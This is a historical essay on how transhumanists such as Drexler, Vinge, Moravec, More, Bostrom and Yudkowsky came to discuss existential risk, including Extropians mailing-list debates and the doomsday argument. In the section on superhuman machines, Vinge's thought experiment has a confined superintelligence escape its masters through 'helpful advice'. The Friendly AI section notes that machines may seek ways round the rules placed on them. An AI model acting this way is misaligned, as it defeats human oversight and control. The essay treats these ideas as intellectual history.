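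The shields would have to be almost everywhere, work without human supervision and reliably tell a dangerous replicator from a harmless microbe. If they got this wrong, they could do the damage they were meant to prevent. An essay on the website Nanotechnology Now (2004) called the idea "seemingly suicidal". Its author offered an alternative but called it insane in its own way, and thought the surest way to survive was to colonise other worlds, which nanotechnology would make feasible. So even this critic accepted step 2 and wanted nanotechnology as a way to escape its dangers.

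Drexler had considered whether people could decline to build assemblers, but he thought that a country that stopped its own research would hand the lead to others, and that a worldwide ban would be almost impossible to enforce. Somebody with no interest in living for a thousand years could share this practical objection. But Drexler also believed that abstaining would mean giving up a great deal. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from a 1991 book he wrote with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, describes how nanotechnology makes some bleak futures seem very unlikely, such as a poor and polluted mid-twenty-first-century world. The chapter also warns that people might build "engines of destruction" able to devastate the world as thoroughly as a nuclear war.

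Drexler later changed his mind about the risk of accidental grey goo. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need machines that roam freely and copy themselves, because fixed factory equipment would work better. If manufacturers used that equipment, nobody would release grey goo by mistake, although somebody might still design it deliberately.

### Machines more intelligent than people

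Drexler also expected superhuman intelligence, and thought people could use it safely if they confined it or gave it rules. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, disagreed, and explained why at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise: a computer might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network and its users might do so together, people might connect themselves very closely to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arose before 2005 or after 2030.

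The statistician I. J. Good had described the runaway process that would follow in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought people would not need to invent anything after the first such machine, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. Vinge thought Good had passed over the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

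Vinge asked his readers to imagine themselves as the prisoner. You are shut in a house with limited access to outside data, and your masters think a million times more slowly than you do. You would have a year to think for every half-minute that passed for them. Vinge had little doubt that over several years of your time you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. The masters would have to take the advice, and they might be suspicious. But a machine is useless if nobody ever takes its advice, so its owners would be under pressure to take some of it.

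He argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competitors would prefer more dangerous models. Even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, he expected work to continue, because each advance in automation gives such a large advantage to whoever has it. He thought a ban on the research would only ensure that someone else made the advance first.

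Vinge then wrote that the "physical extinction of the human race is one possibility," though not necessarily the most frightening. People might survive as animals do among people. Minds roughly equal to ours might exist as components of larger machines, and these minds might be so single-minded that today we would put them in a mental hospital.

None of this made Vinge pessimistic about technology in general, and he had hoped to find a safer route. He recommended research that would make people more intelligent by working closely with computers, such as letting teams of humans and machines enter chess tournaments, or connecting prosthetic limbs to nerves. But he admitted that he was no longer sure these projects were safer. A reviewer had pointed out that they could create a sinister elite. Vinge added that evolution has made people competitive in deadly ways, so a mind that engineers built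 from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human mind.

Vinge accepted step 3, but he thought nobody would get to make the choice described in step 4. People could only influence how the change began, as a small push can determine where an avalanche starts. Even this would be difficult, because he defined the Singularity as the point where existing models of the future stop working, and nobody can study how to make it safe if they can't foresee anything beyond it. One post in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* offered a partial answer. It argued that creatures far simpler than people cope well enough with the parts of human behaviour that matter to them, so people might predict a few simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts. Step 5 depends entirely on some prediction of this kind being possible.

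### Machine successors

Some enthusiasts agreed that machines might replace humanity but didn't regard it as a disaster. The best known was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He knew Drexler's proposals, having reviewed *Engines of Creation* for *Technology Review* in 1986. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described a "postbiological" world in which humanity's artificial descendants have taken over. People would benefit from the machines' work for a time, but eventually the machines would go their own way, as children do, and their human parents would "silently fade away". He thought very little would be lost. He also expected some people to join the machines by having their minds copied into computers.

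Moravec did not expect this at once, because machines that reasoned well still could not do much in the physical world. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he noted that Carnegie Mellon had built two chess computers good enough to rank among the world's top hundred players, while roboticists could produce only a complicated, unreliable device to find and move the pieces. But he had no doubt about the direction of progress. According to Vinge, most researchers at a 1992 meeting on how to build a thinking machine agreed with Moravec's estimate that computer hardware was ten to forty years from matching the human brain.

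Hope for these technologies did not always turn to fear. Moravec accepted that they could end humanity, but he thought that what mattered was minds and their achievements, which machines would carry on. A transhumanist who expected machines to take over would have good reason for alarm if they shared Leslie's doubts about machine consciousness, or if they wanted to live to see the future themselves.

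Vinge was unsure even about the best outcome. He wrote that we might ask for humans to become their own successors and to treat kindly those who preferred to stay as they were. Such people could live for as long as the universe allowed. But a mind that never grew would begin to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and one that did grow might have little sympathy for the person it had once been. He concluded that the new era was "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". This is a serious difficulty for step 1, and Vinge raised it even though he found the prospect attractive.

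### Risk and the Extropians

Max More's *The Extropian Principles* (1996), a statement of what Extropians believed, is far more cheerful. The first of its five principles, "Boundless Expansion", meant seeking more intelligence and an unlimited lifespan, removing political, cultural, biological and psychological limits, and spreading into the universe "without end". More accused "apocalyptic environmentalism" of hallucinating catastrophe and irresponsibly predicting doom, and he recommended the economist Julian Simon, who argued that human ingenuity overcomes shortages.

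In this version of the *Principles*, More gave the dangers of new technology about half a sentence. He wrote that Extropians "favor careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but would neither stifle progress nor "cringe before the unfamiliar". But he also put *Engines of Creation* and *Mind Children* among the ten books he most wanted newcomers to read. Anyone who followed his advice would have learned about grey goo from a writer who shared their hopes and could not easily be dismissed as an enemy of progress.

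Max More discussed risk mainly as something people take with their own bodies. He acknowledged that experimenting on oneself is dangerous, but Extropians wanted to judge the dangers for themselves and take responsibility for the outcome. That position is coherent for memory-enhancing drugs, but it doesn't work for a replicator that escapes from a laboratory, because the people it kills never agreed to the experiment and nobody is left to hold the experimenter responsible.

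His principle of "spontaneous order" has a similar problem. More trusted markets because they gather knowledge that no expert has and let people learn from mistakes, but learning from a mistake requires someone to survive it. Bell and Taillandier find this argument in the list of frequently asked questions that Bostrom and others wrote for the World Transhumanist Association in 1999. The list described "species-destroying scenarios" involving future artificial intelligence or nanotechnology, from which humanity would have no chance to learn by trial and error. Bell and Taillandier add that Bostrom came to doubt that markets would deal with such risks, because reducing them earns little money now, even if it helps humanity survive. He wanted states to cooperate instead.

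The carefree libertarians in California and the anxious philosophers in Europe overlapped too much to be separate camps. Bell and Taillandier describe the association's founders as a group of Extropians, and More and Tom Morrow were among the roughly two dozen people who drafted the Transhumanist Declaration in 1998. The two tragedies in the version that Bostrom later reprinted, extinction and needless prohibition, correspond to steps 3 and 4. That version also calls for research into the long-term consequences of technology and for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented". People who wanted no government at all could sign that only if they interpreted "social order" broadly.

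More also kept revising his own document. In the August 1992 version, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he promised "infinite existence" and more "personal power". Both phrases were gone by 1996. In *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) asked the Extropians' mailing list to criticise a new draft, and by then the five principles had grown to seven. In the 2003 version, summarised in Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, "Boundless Expansion" had become "perpetual progress" and "dynamic optimism" had become "practical optimism". These changes are small, and perpetual progress is still an ambitious aim. They suggest that More had become more careful about how he sounded, but they are weak evidence that he had become afraid.

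### Yudkowsky's change of view

The clearest change of mind was Eliezer Yudkowsky's. In November 1996, when he was seventeen, he published an online essay called "Staring into the Singularity". It opens with a calculation. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and artificial intelligences take over the research once they are as capable as people. Two years later their speed doubles, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and so on. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), by which time speed has in theory become infinite.

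No physical process can continue like that for ever, and the calculation assumes that research needs only faster thinking, when engineers must also build factories and test chips. But Yudkowsky was also making a moral argument. About 150,000 people die every day, and he was sick of it. He argued that if a greater intelligence could end disease, hunger and ageing, each day's delay meant that many more deaths, so the most useful thing anyone could do was to bring the Singularity closer.

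In essays he wrote in 2008, Yudkowsky recalled that he had not worried about what an intelligent machine would do because he had assumed that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and do it. If that were true, making a machine intelligent enough would also make it safe, with no extra work. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute to speed up the development of artificial intelligence.

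The next year Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length text on how to design a machine that would remain benevolent as it grew more intelligent. He no longer thought this would happen by itself, since a machine might be excellent at achieving its goals and those goals might still be terrible for people. He did not want to confine the machine or bind it with rules, and here he had something in common with Vinge. A machine whose goals conflict with a rule has a reason to look for a way round it. Yudkowsky proposed instead to build a machine whose own goal was to be friendly. It would treat its programmers' description of friendliness as possibly mistaken, so that it would welcome corrections.

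One failure he described was a machine confusing a means with an end. In Bostrom's 2002 version, which Beard and Torres say echoes Yudkowsky, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. The mistake lies in the instructions, since the machine does what it was told and is neither hostile nor malfunctioning in the ordinary sense.

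Yudkowsky still wanted the Singularity. In the plans he circulated around 2000, he argued for reaching it quickly, partly because he feared that people with advanced nanotechnology would probably destroy themselves and thought a superintelligence might arrive in time to stop them. His Friendly AI work of 2001 added a condition to this plan. He concluded only later that the design would most likely go wrong. Beard and Torres place him with the inventor Ray Kurzweil among the most optimistic transhumanists, which is fair to his writing of the 1990s but leaves out most of what he did afterwards.

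### Taillandier's account

The political theorist Apolline Taillandier traces how transhumanists' ideas of the future changed in *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, an essay whose title echoes More's first principle. She distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative visions of the posthuman, and finds in them stories of revolution, of gradual improvement through the ethical use of technology, and of reducing existential risk so that intelligence and civilisation last. The word "conservative" can fit even people who want to redesign human beings, if their first concern is to avoid losing everything. Bell and Taillandier similarly think that Bostrom's later work would leave the present international order largely as it is.

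Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, which borrows Yudkowsky's title, connects these visions to different beliefs about who or what makes history. One is a belief in the unlimited liberty of individuals to remake themselves with technology, another in the market's ability to order scattered knowledge, and a third in rationally adding up everyone's interests over the long term. These differences help explain why some transhumanists worried more than others who read the same books. Someone who cares mainly about individual liberty will see a government ban as the nearest threat, while someone who adds up interests over millions of years will, like Parfit, see extinction as by far the greatest loss.

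The account describes what transhumanists emphasised better than it describes the order of events. Drexler published his chapter on destruction in 1986, two years before the first issue of *Extropy*, and Vinge named extinction as a possibility three years before Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity could not come soon enough. The fear was there almost from the beginning. In the late 1990s more people came to share it, and the movement's official documents began to give it as much space as they gave the dangers of prohibition.

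In a working paper on effective altruism, Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, gives a less charitable explanation for a later period. Gleiberman describes a strategy of turning transhumanist optimism into a concern with safety while continuing to advocate the same technologies. Drexler was already combining advocacy with warnings in the 1980s, long before effective altruism existed. Anyone who sincerely accepts steps 3 and 4 will also warn about these technologies and want people to build them, so we cannot tell from the combination alone whether someone is following a strategy or an argument.

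## Where were the separate dangers first discussed together?

In the late 1990s, a lawyer, a philosophy student and several programmers compared dangers such as grey goo, asteroids and nuclear war on the Extropians' mailing list, where somebody often replied within hours. Isaac Asimov and John Leslie had each written a book surveying the ways humanity might end, but both had worked alone. Thousands of messages from the list survive in public archives, including four exchanges between August 1998 and July 1999 that come close to the subject of the later field.

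### The organisations and the people they shared

The Extropy Institute, which ran the list, seemed an unlikely place to discuss extinction. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story in the British newspaper the *Observer*, presented the Extropians as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" unconcerned about ecology or limits to growth. The institute's conferences were hopeful too. The announcement for *Extro 4*, held in California in August 1999, listed talks on genetic engineering and longer lives, and an address by Max More on amending "the human constitution". Greg Burch, a Houston attorney and the institute's vice president, invited list members to contribute to an after-dinner session there on the years 2000 to 2020 (Burch, 1999, *EXTRO4*). He was preparing it with Billy Brown, a programmer, and other Texan members.

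The World Transhumanist Association's *Journal of Transhumanism* let members develop arguments at a length that is hard to manage in an email. Drexler's Foresight Institute concentrated on nanotechnology, but its audience overlapped with the others'. At the end of 1999 the magazine *Cryonics* told readers that it would cover Extro 4 and Foresight's conferences, evidently expecting them to care about both.

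The Singularity Institute came last, in July 2000, a year after the last of the four exchanges. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) wanted to finish a self-improving artificial intelligence by 2010, preferably by 2005, before more destructive technologies arrived.

The same people belonged to several of these groups, so the number of organisations exaggerates how many people were involved. Bostrom co-founded the association, argued on the Extropians' list and spoke at a Foresight gathering in 2001. More led the Extropy Institute and helped to draft the association's Declaration. Vernor Vinge joined a discussion of the Singularity on the list in September 1998 and spoke at Extro 4 the next summer. In *A double feature on the extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) also counts Eric Drexler, Marvin Minsky, Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo among the prominent Extropians.

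### August 1998: Bostrom's list of threats

On 12 August 1998 a member, Doug Bailey, recommended Leslie's *The End of the World* to anyone who wanted some really frightening reading. Bostrom, who was studying philosophy at the London School of Economics, replied that its doomsday argument was probably the most important thing to have happened in philosophy for a long time, and that every self-respecting transhumanist ought to have an opinion on it. In *The Doomsday argument* (1997), a message to the same list a year earlier, he had called the argument a potential refutation of the core of the transhumanist world-view. People who hoped for a very long future had reason to worry about an argument that it would be short.

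By 28 August, members were writing under the heading "Doomsday Argument is Overemphasized". One of them, Colin, thought that if the argument was true, nobody could do anything about it. Bostrom disagreed, writing that even if doom was likely to strike soon, people could lower the risk by reducing "the various empirical threats". He named "black goo", meteor impacts, high-energy physics experiments, nuclear and germ warfare, and environmental collapse.

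His reason was mathematical. The doomsday argument takes the chance of early extinction that the ordinary evidence supports and raises it. Suppose, for illustration, that it multiplies the odds by ten. An ordinary risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, which become 10 to 9, a risk of about 53%. If people first reduce the ordinary risk to 1%, the same step raises it only to about 9%. The reduction can come from watching for comets or from banning a weapon, since every threat adds to the same starting figure.

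Leslie had already listed much the same threats, but he had belonged to no group that could be asked what its role should be. Later that day, a member called den Otter raised that question, asking whether anyone had proposed a role for the World Transhumanist Association or the Extropy Institute apart from educating the public. Bostrom guessed that the association's work would be mainly educational for the near future, though he included in this "developing our own thinking on these issues". He also wanted risks, and strategies for minimising them, to become much more prominent within transhumanism, but he offered no plan and did not say which threat should come first.

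The wider debate about the doomsday argument ended three days later without agreement. Hanson (1998), in *Doomsday Closing Argument*, described the usual way of estimating the chance of doom as imagining various destructive processes and then choosing a probability distribution over how often they occur. Bostrom replied that the doomsday argument did not show that doom was near, and that some interpretations might still fit the transhumanist vision of the future. By then both men were writing about "doom" as a single quantity and hardly mentioned what might cause it.

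### January 1999: the "most probable kill"

The second exchange began when Bryan Moss suggested a game in which members would predict how the next few major technologies would turn out, so that they could have a good laugh in fifty years. Yudkowsky (1999), then nineteen, replied on 5 January in *Major Technologies*. He expected three technologies to matter most: collaborative filtering, which uses many people's judgements to sort information; "neurohacking", or altering the brain to improve it; and nanotechnology.

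His closing summary included the line: "Most probable kill: Grey goo; nuclear war provoked by a nanotech threat." He was judging the forecast as a whole, and did not ask how each technology was most likely to kill everyone. He thought neurohacking would lead to religious riots and government bans, but he named no way it might kill everyone. He presented artificial intelligence only as a rescue, calling its rapid success humanity's "primary hope of survival" and, confusingly, also a "quick kill". He expected humanity's fate to be decided by 2025.

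He proposed severe precautions against nanotechnology. Researchers would have to work in threes rather than pairs and submit to the best available lie detection. Ideally, the equipment would sit on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon, though he admitted this was unlikely.

Billy Brown (1999) replied within an hour and a half. He assured Yudkowsky that the people at Foresight took grey goo seriously, and then turned to what he called "the puny stuff". He argued that nuclear weapons could not end civilisation, and that the worst possible war would kill huge numbers of people and set industry back to its pre-Second World War level for a couple of decades, but the survivors would still reach a Singularity. He claimed that people who disagreed had not studied the numbers, but he gave none himself and did not mention nuclear winter.

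Yudkowsky did not dispute the estimate, and asked whether humanity would have a better chance of surviving "the second time around". He guessed that it might not. He thought the industry needed for nanotechnology would probably recover faster than the Internet, and that a frightened public would turn against harmless ways of raising intelligence more than against destructive machines. His answer was a guess based on another guess, but the question was good because it addressed how one disaster would change the odds of surviving the next. Someone who studied only nuclear war would have had little reason to ask it.

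The two men also disagreed about war fought with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky accepted that active shields, the defensive machines Drexler had proposed, might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but he thought they would always lose to "red goo", nanotechnology designed as a weapon. A country could develop such weapons with less warning than nuclear ones and gain more by striking first, so the fear of retaliation that had restrained the nuclear powers would no longer deter attacks. Threatened governments might then launch their missiles while they still could. He said the only "halfway sane" analysis was in "Nanotechnology and International Security", a paper Mark Gubrud had presented at a Foresight conference in 1997.

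Brown had been thinking of accidents, and agreed that military use was different. He thought the outcome depended on whether software that could design complex machines without human engineers arrived before the first assembler or at about the same time. Yudkowsky took the same two possibilities and reversed the results:

| | Automated design comes well before the first assembler | Automated design and primitive assemblers arrive together |
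|---|---|---|
| Brown | Probably a very short arms race, then a war with few survivors | Governments have time to adjust, with a good chance of avoiding war |
| Yudkowsky | The winner takes over the world without much fuss | Unstable competition and wars fought with half-finished weapons |

Both sets of predictions are plausible, which suggests that neither man had much evidence for his. Anders Sandberg had already asked Brown, "On what assumptions do you base these predictions?"

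Others challenged Brown on the details. He had argued that grey goo would be short of energy because it would have to live on organic matter and sunlight, while defenders could mass-produce their machines using power from the electrical grid. Eugene Leitl asked what would power the grid ("Magical fairy-dust?") and pointed out that a defence also needs reconnaissance, transport and planning.

Yudkowsky repeatedly argued that attack was advancing faster than defence. On 9 January he recalled pointing out in an earlier debate that no one had proposed a shield able to withstand nuclear weapons, and being told that this wasn't fair. Two days later Sandberg (1999) objected that Yudkowsky had changed the question from how to stop hostile machines to how to stop anything an enemy might use. He compared this to expecting an elevator's safety systems to cope with somebody blowing up the building. Sandberg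 wanted a proper threat analysis, with a "threat matrix" comparing each weapon with each possible countermeasure to show where the big holes were and where one side had a clear advantage.

Sandberg's proposal came closer to a research method than anything else in the exchange. It would have made members consider which defences worked against which dangers, and stop rejecting a measure merely because it failed against something else. But the conversation moved on, and by 19 January Yudkowsky and Brown were discussing whether a planet could defend itself against comets and giant lasers. Yudkowsky thought the attacker would have the advantage because it would have a whole solar system to hide in and no fragile population to protect. The same day Dan Clemmensen wrote that any reasonable projection without a Singularity ended in catastrophe, so a good Singularity was the best bet. He thought nobody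 could predict whether it would be good, but that delaying it would gain people little if it was bad and mean more of them died waiting if it was good.

### April 1999: is grey goo a fantasy?

On 5 April Yudkowsky's *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) announced a new mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. He would approve each member, and he excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a future was "desirable in principle". A week later Lyle Burkhead (1999), in *LIST: the Gooies*, copied the announcement almost phrase by phrase but replaced the Singularity with grey goo. He began, "Everybody talks about the Grey Goo, but nobody *does* anything about it." He promised that if the Singularity turned out to be an artificial intelligence, his group would make sure it was dedicated to making goo.

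Burkhead wrote this because he thought grey goo was absurd, but others on the list disagreed. Mitchell Porter defined it as microscopic, non-biological replicators that live freely and multiply fast enough to threaten most life on Earth, and asked what was so fantastic about that. Burkhead gave three reasons. Small organisms have no general advantage over large ones, so an ecosystem of artificial life would contain creatures of every size. Anything that lives freely and copies itself is biological in a broad sense, and must compete for energy and avoid predators. Finally, replicators are so complicated that designing them would take decades.

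Burch, the institute's vice president, expressed no view on grey goo in its original form, which he said people had discussed long before in the Internet newsgroup sci.nanotech. But he believed that much simpler molecular machines could destroy a planet's ecology. He pointed out that computer viruses cause havoc without being intelligent, since they need only copy themselves. He declined to give details because he thought it irresponsible to discuss them in public. That may have been prudent, but it meant Burkhead had no argument to examine.

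Yudkowsky replied with a sketch in which goo has eaten three cities and Burkhead saves everyone by announcing that it must be biological. The sketch was a fair reply to the second reason, since calling a replicator biological doesn't make it harmless, but it was weaker against the others. Damien Sullivan added himself to the story and proposed lighting a match. If the goo consisted of tiny diamond machines, he wrote, it was finely divided carbon and ought to explode like coal dust. He also wondered how it could dismantle cars and power stations, and what would power it, since diamond takes a lot of energy to work. Yudkowsky had said that goo might take ten years to spread, and Sullivan answered that this would give people plenty of time to fight it.

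A chemist or an engineer might have raised these objections, and they were stronger than Burkhead's. But they applied to only one design, and Burch had been careful not to rely on any particular design.

The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. Burkhead insisted on 19 April that an ecology of mechanical replicators could well threaten natural life, and he answered the idea that it would not with "far from it". He denied only that the replicators would form a uniform goo that spread very suddenly. He thought the real goo had already arrived in the form of corporations clearing the rainforest, which was too slow and familiar to alarm his opponents.

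Leitl answered the next day. He expected that nobody would live to see whatever new ecosystem emerged, and he thought the threat so large that people could not tolerate even "99.99% uncertainties", presumably meaning that 99.99% certainty of safety was not enough. With about six billion people alive in 1999, a 0.01% chance of killing everyone amounts to 600,000 expected deaths, which would justify some expensive precautions. But people can make the same calculation for any fatal scenario they can imagine, so it is useful only if someone can show that the true probability is nearer to one in ten thousand than to one in ten billion, and neither Leitl nor Burkhead had a way to do that.

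The reasoning appealed to at least one rich man. In April 2000 Yudkowsky quoted a message from Steven Kirsch, an Internet entrepreneur, about how best to spend a billion dollars in five years. Kirsch would start with preserving the planet. He thought the chance of its destruction was small, but saw no point in helping people in other ways if they were all going to die.

### July 1999: how to kill a spacefaring civilisation

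Brown (1999) started the last exchange on 27 July with *The Extinction Challenge*, because he was tired of hearing that civilisations in space might simply die out. He asked for any disaster, natural or artificial, that could completely wipe out an advanced spacefaring species. The species would have self-sustaining colonies in several solar systems, across at least a few dozen cubic light-years. Its members would be as intelligent and diverse as modern people, so nobody could assume that they all made "exactly the same idiotic mistake at the same time". To make the challenge easier, Brown ruled out nanotechnology and conscious machines. He promised to explain how the species could survive each disaster and to let the list's members judge.

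Burch complained that he couldn't kill them without nanotechnology and at least some artificial intelligence, though he thought he could with both. Robert Bradbury thought it made no sense to exclude such useful machines, because any technical civilisation would probably develop them. He also doubted that the colonies were necessary, since a civilisation on one planet could survive if it had scattered trillions of microscopic dormant machines, ready to avenge or rebuild it.

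That night Brown posted a harder version, "The Major League Extinction Challenge", which gave the victims Drexler's nanotechnology, conscious machines and the ability to copy their minds into computers. He defined a "bona fide extinction" as the eradication of all sentient life and of any systems that would re-create it. It did not count if a superintelligence or a group mind replaced the original species. The disaster also had to match what astronomers see and leave a universe in which new species could evolve, because the discussion had grown out of Robin Hanson's Great Filter.

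Brown's rule about replacement means that the future Hans Moravec described, in which human beings fade away and machines continue, would not be an extinction. Someone who wanted the human species to survive would find the rule perverse, and someone who thought machines could never be conscious would say that Moravec's future did meet Brown's definition. Brown had no category for a civilisation that survived but lost most of what it might have become. He was asking how minds could vanish from a region of space, which is a narrower question than what would be a disaster for humanity.

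Brown credited Yudkowsky with the only plausible answer so far, which was that superintelligences keep improving themselves until their goal systems collapse and they stop acting. Yudkowsky doubted it, because it required every member of a civilisation to upgrade at about the same rate, and no one to notice the danger while they still wanted to avoid it. He also suggested that each superintelligence leaves the universe by a method that sets off something like a supernova, but admitted that some species would refuse to leave that way.

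He then returned to January's theme, arguing that every advance in technology had helped attackers more than defenders and made global destruction easier. If the trend continued, he said, "one guy with a basement lab" would eventually be able to blow up the planet.

Brown replied on 29 July that the trend came from humanity's temporary situation. He argued that nuclear weapons were so dangerous because people could not spread out far enough on one planet, and biological weapons because people could not yet improve their immune systems. Even without artificial intelligence, he expected settlement in space, sealed habitats and better genetic engineering to reverse the trend within a century. He conceded that no candidate for his challenge really worked, and concluded that the difficulty was surviving the present transition, when destructive technology was advancing and there was no room to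 deploy countermeasures.

Starting from a puzzle about hypothetical aliens, Brown concluded that the danger to humanity is greatest now and will last for a limited time. His case for the limit is shaky, because Yudkowsky had already argued that attackers would have the advantage in space, and Brown did not answer him here. But if Brown was right, efforts to help people survive the next hundred years would be worth far more than the same efforts later, whichever weapon they protected against.

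### What made comparison easy

No discipline controlled the list. Burch signed his messages as an attorney and wilderness guide, and Brown offered to write web pages and Visual Basic programs for the Extropians. Hanson wrote from an economics department and Sandberg from a technical university in Stockholm. No editor had to approve posts, so Brown's opinion of nuclear war could appear beside a discussion of nanotechnology. A journal of atmospheric science would not have published the two together. Nobody had the authority to reject Sandberg's request for a matrix of all weapons and countermeasures as outside his field.

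But these discussions lacked evidence. Members rarely cited measurements, and they could settle a point about fallout or soot only if somebody happened to know the literature. In June 1999 one long-standing member warned the others against nostalgia, saying the list had also had argumentative and poorly informed subscribers in the early 1990s. When Yudkowsky announced his own list, he mentioned similar complaints: too many bad posts, too little about what to do now, and nobody with the resources to do it.

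Members also shared an interest in the far future. Brown, Yudkowsky and Clemmensen all judged a disaster largely by whether anyone would be left afterwards to reach the Singularity. This common measure let them compare dangers as different as a bomb and a replicator. It also explains how Brown could call a war that killed enormous numbers of people "puny". Parfit ranked the outcomes similarly when he compared killing 99% of humanity with killing 100%, but he never suggested that killing 99% would be a minor disaster.

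*META: New horizons for the Extropians list* (1999) raised the possibility of dividing the list into separate forums for nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, biotechnology and so on, though it acknowledged that the distinctions would sometimes be hard to draw. A split would have made it easier for subscribers to follow their own interests, but the nanotechnologists might have stopped talking to the people who worried about pathogens.

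### The limits of the archive

Four exchanges are a tiny sample. The index for August 2000, *Extropians By Subject*, lists 1,633 messages, and at that rate the mailing list would carry nearly 20,000 a year. The subjects that month included life extension, copyright, gun control, the safety of tofu and a humorous notice that the world would end on 29 September. Hardly any of the headings concern extinction. Someone who searched the archive only for talk of doom could easily conclude that members discussed little else. Some dates in the archive may also be wrong, because the same index includes messages apparently sent in 1996 and 2036.

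The public archive of the extropians mailing list begins in 1996, about five years after the list did. In June 1999 Harvey Newstrom explained that the early list had been for paying members, who were not allowed to copy messages to anyone else, and that nobody had archived it. Yudkowsky compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria, but More replied that the messages did exist. Without access to them, historians can't tell whether members were already comparing dangers in 1992. A reader of *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* pointed out a later gap of about a year and a half between the end of the older archive and the start of the successor list's.

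Much of the conversation was never public. Members of Yudkowsky's Singularitarian list had to treat its messages as semi-confidential, Burch kept his most alarming ideas to himself, and nobody posted a transcript of the dinners. Foresight's staff had probably thought about nanotechnology's dangers for longer than anyone, but they appear in these exchanges almost entirely through the remarks of Brown, who trusted them, and Yudkowsky, who thought them naive. Burch's mention of sci.nanotech shows that people were also arguing elsewhere, perhaps earlier and with more knowledge of chemistry.

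Influence is also hard to trace from the messages alone. In August 1998 Bostrom listed threats that he would discuss again in 2002. This shows that his interest lasted, but not that the mailing list gave him the ideas, which could also have come from Leslie's book, his own research or his friends. Yudkowsky reposted his comic sketch about the goo half an hour after the first version, adding a line in which Bostrom calls for nuclear weapons against it. That is decent evidence that members associated Bostrom with disasters by April 1999, but it doesn't show whether Bostrom read the sketch.

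## Can the risk of extinction be estimated without naming a cause?

Members of the Extropians' mailing list argued for months about grey goo and nuclear war but had no good way to estimate the probability of either. Several were also interested in arguments about extinction that don't consider its causes. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom distinguished direct estimates of humanity's prospects from indirect ones. For a direct estimate, you judge each danger separately and then combine the probabilities, as Leslie's reviewer Ronald Bracewell had recommended. An indirect estimate starts from general facts about our situation, such as how many people have lived or the lack of any visible sign of other civilizations. Bostrom knew of only a few indirect arguments, but he valued them because they require few guesses about future technology.

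These arguments all involve observation selection effects, biases that arise because only observers can collect evidence. A survey of elderly lion tamers would make the job look safe because it would leave out the tamers who were killed. For the same reason, our survival so far is weak evidence that humanity is unlikely to go extinct. Even if life dies out on nearly every Earth-like planet before intelligence evolves, any intelligent observers will live on a planet where life survived.

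### The doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived the doomsday argument in the early 1980s, and John Leslie became its main defender. *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom, 1996) introduces it with two urns. One holds ten balls and the other a million, each set numbered from 1 upwards, and you don't know which urn is which. You draw a ball from the left-hand urn and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so you can be about 99.999% sure the left-hand urn is the small one. Carter and Leslie apply the same reasoning to people, with birth order in place of the numbers on the balls.

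Suppose about 100 billion people have lived so far, and the eventual total will be either 200 billion or 100 trillion. If you think of yourself as a random member of all the people who will ever live, your chance of having your particular birth rank is 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 100 trillion on the larger. Your rank is 500 times likelier if the total is small. Suppose that, after reading about bombs and viruses, you had given the smaller total a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, you multiply those odds by 500, which gives 500 to 19, or a probability of about 96%.

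The factor of 500 depends on which futures you compare. If the larger total were 100 quadrillion people, the factor would be 500,000. So the more people a future contains, the more the argument counts against it.

At roughly 130 million births a year, another 100 billion people would take more than 750 years to be born, so the end in this example is not close. Bostrom points out in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book on selection effects, that the argument implies extinction within the next 200 years only with further assumptions about population and future risks.

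Richard Gott, another astrophysicist, published a separate version in *Nature* in 1993 that doesn't need the initial 5%. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth of all humans, 90% of them will be right. Since 100 billion people have lived so far, this reasoning gives you 90% confidence that the total will stay below a trillion. Bostrom rejects this version because it ignores everything else we know, so Gott's figure would stay the same even if astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth.

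### Bostrom's defence

Bostrom wrote that he had probably met more than a hundred objections to the doomsday argument, many of which contradicted one another, and he thought most of them failed. One common objection is that people have always known roughly when they were born, so they have learned nothing new. He answered with a thought experiment from Leslie's book, in which you are in a sealed room and have forgotten your birth rank. If you then learned that it was above 200 billion, you would know that the smaller total was wrong. So if you learn instead that it is below 200 billion, the smaller total must become more likely, or your beliefs are inconsistent. Having known your rank all along makes no difference if you had never considered what it implied.

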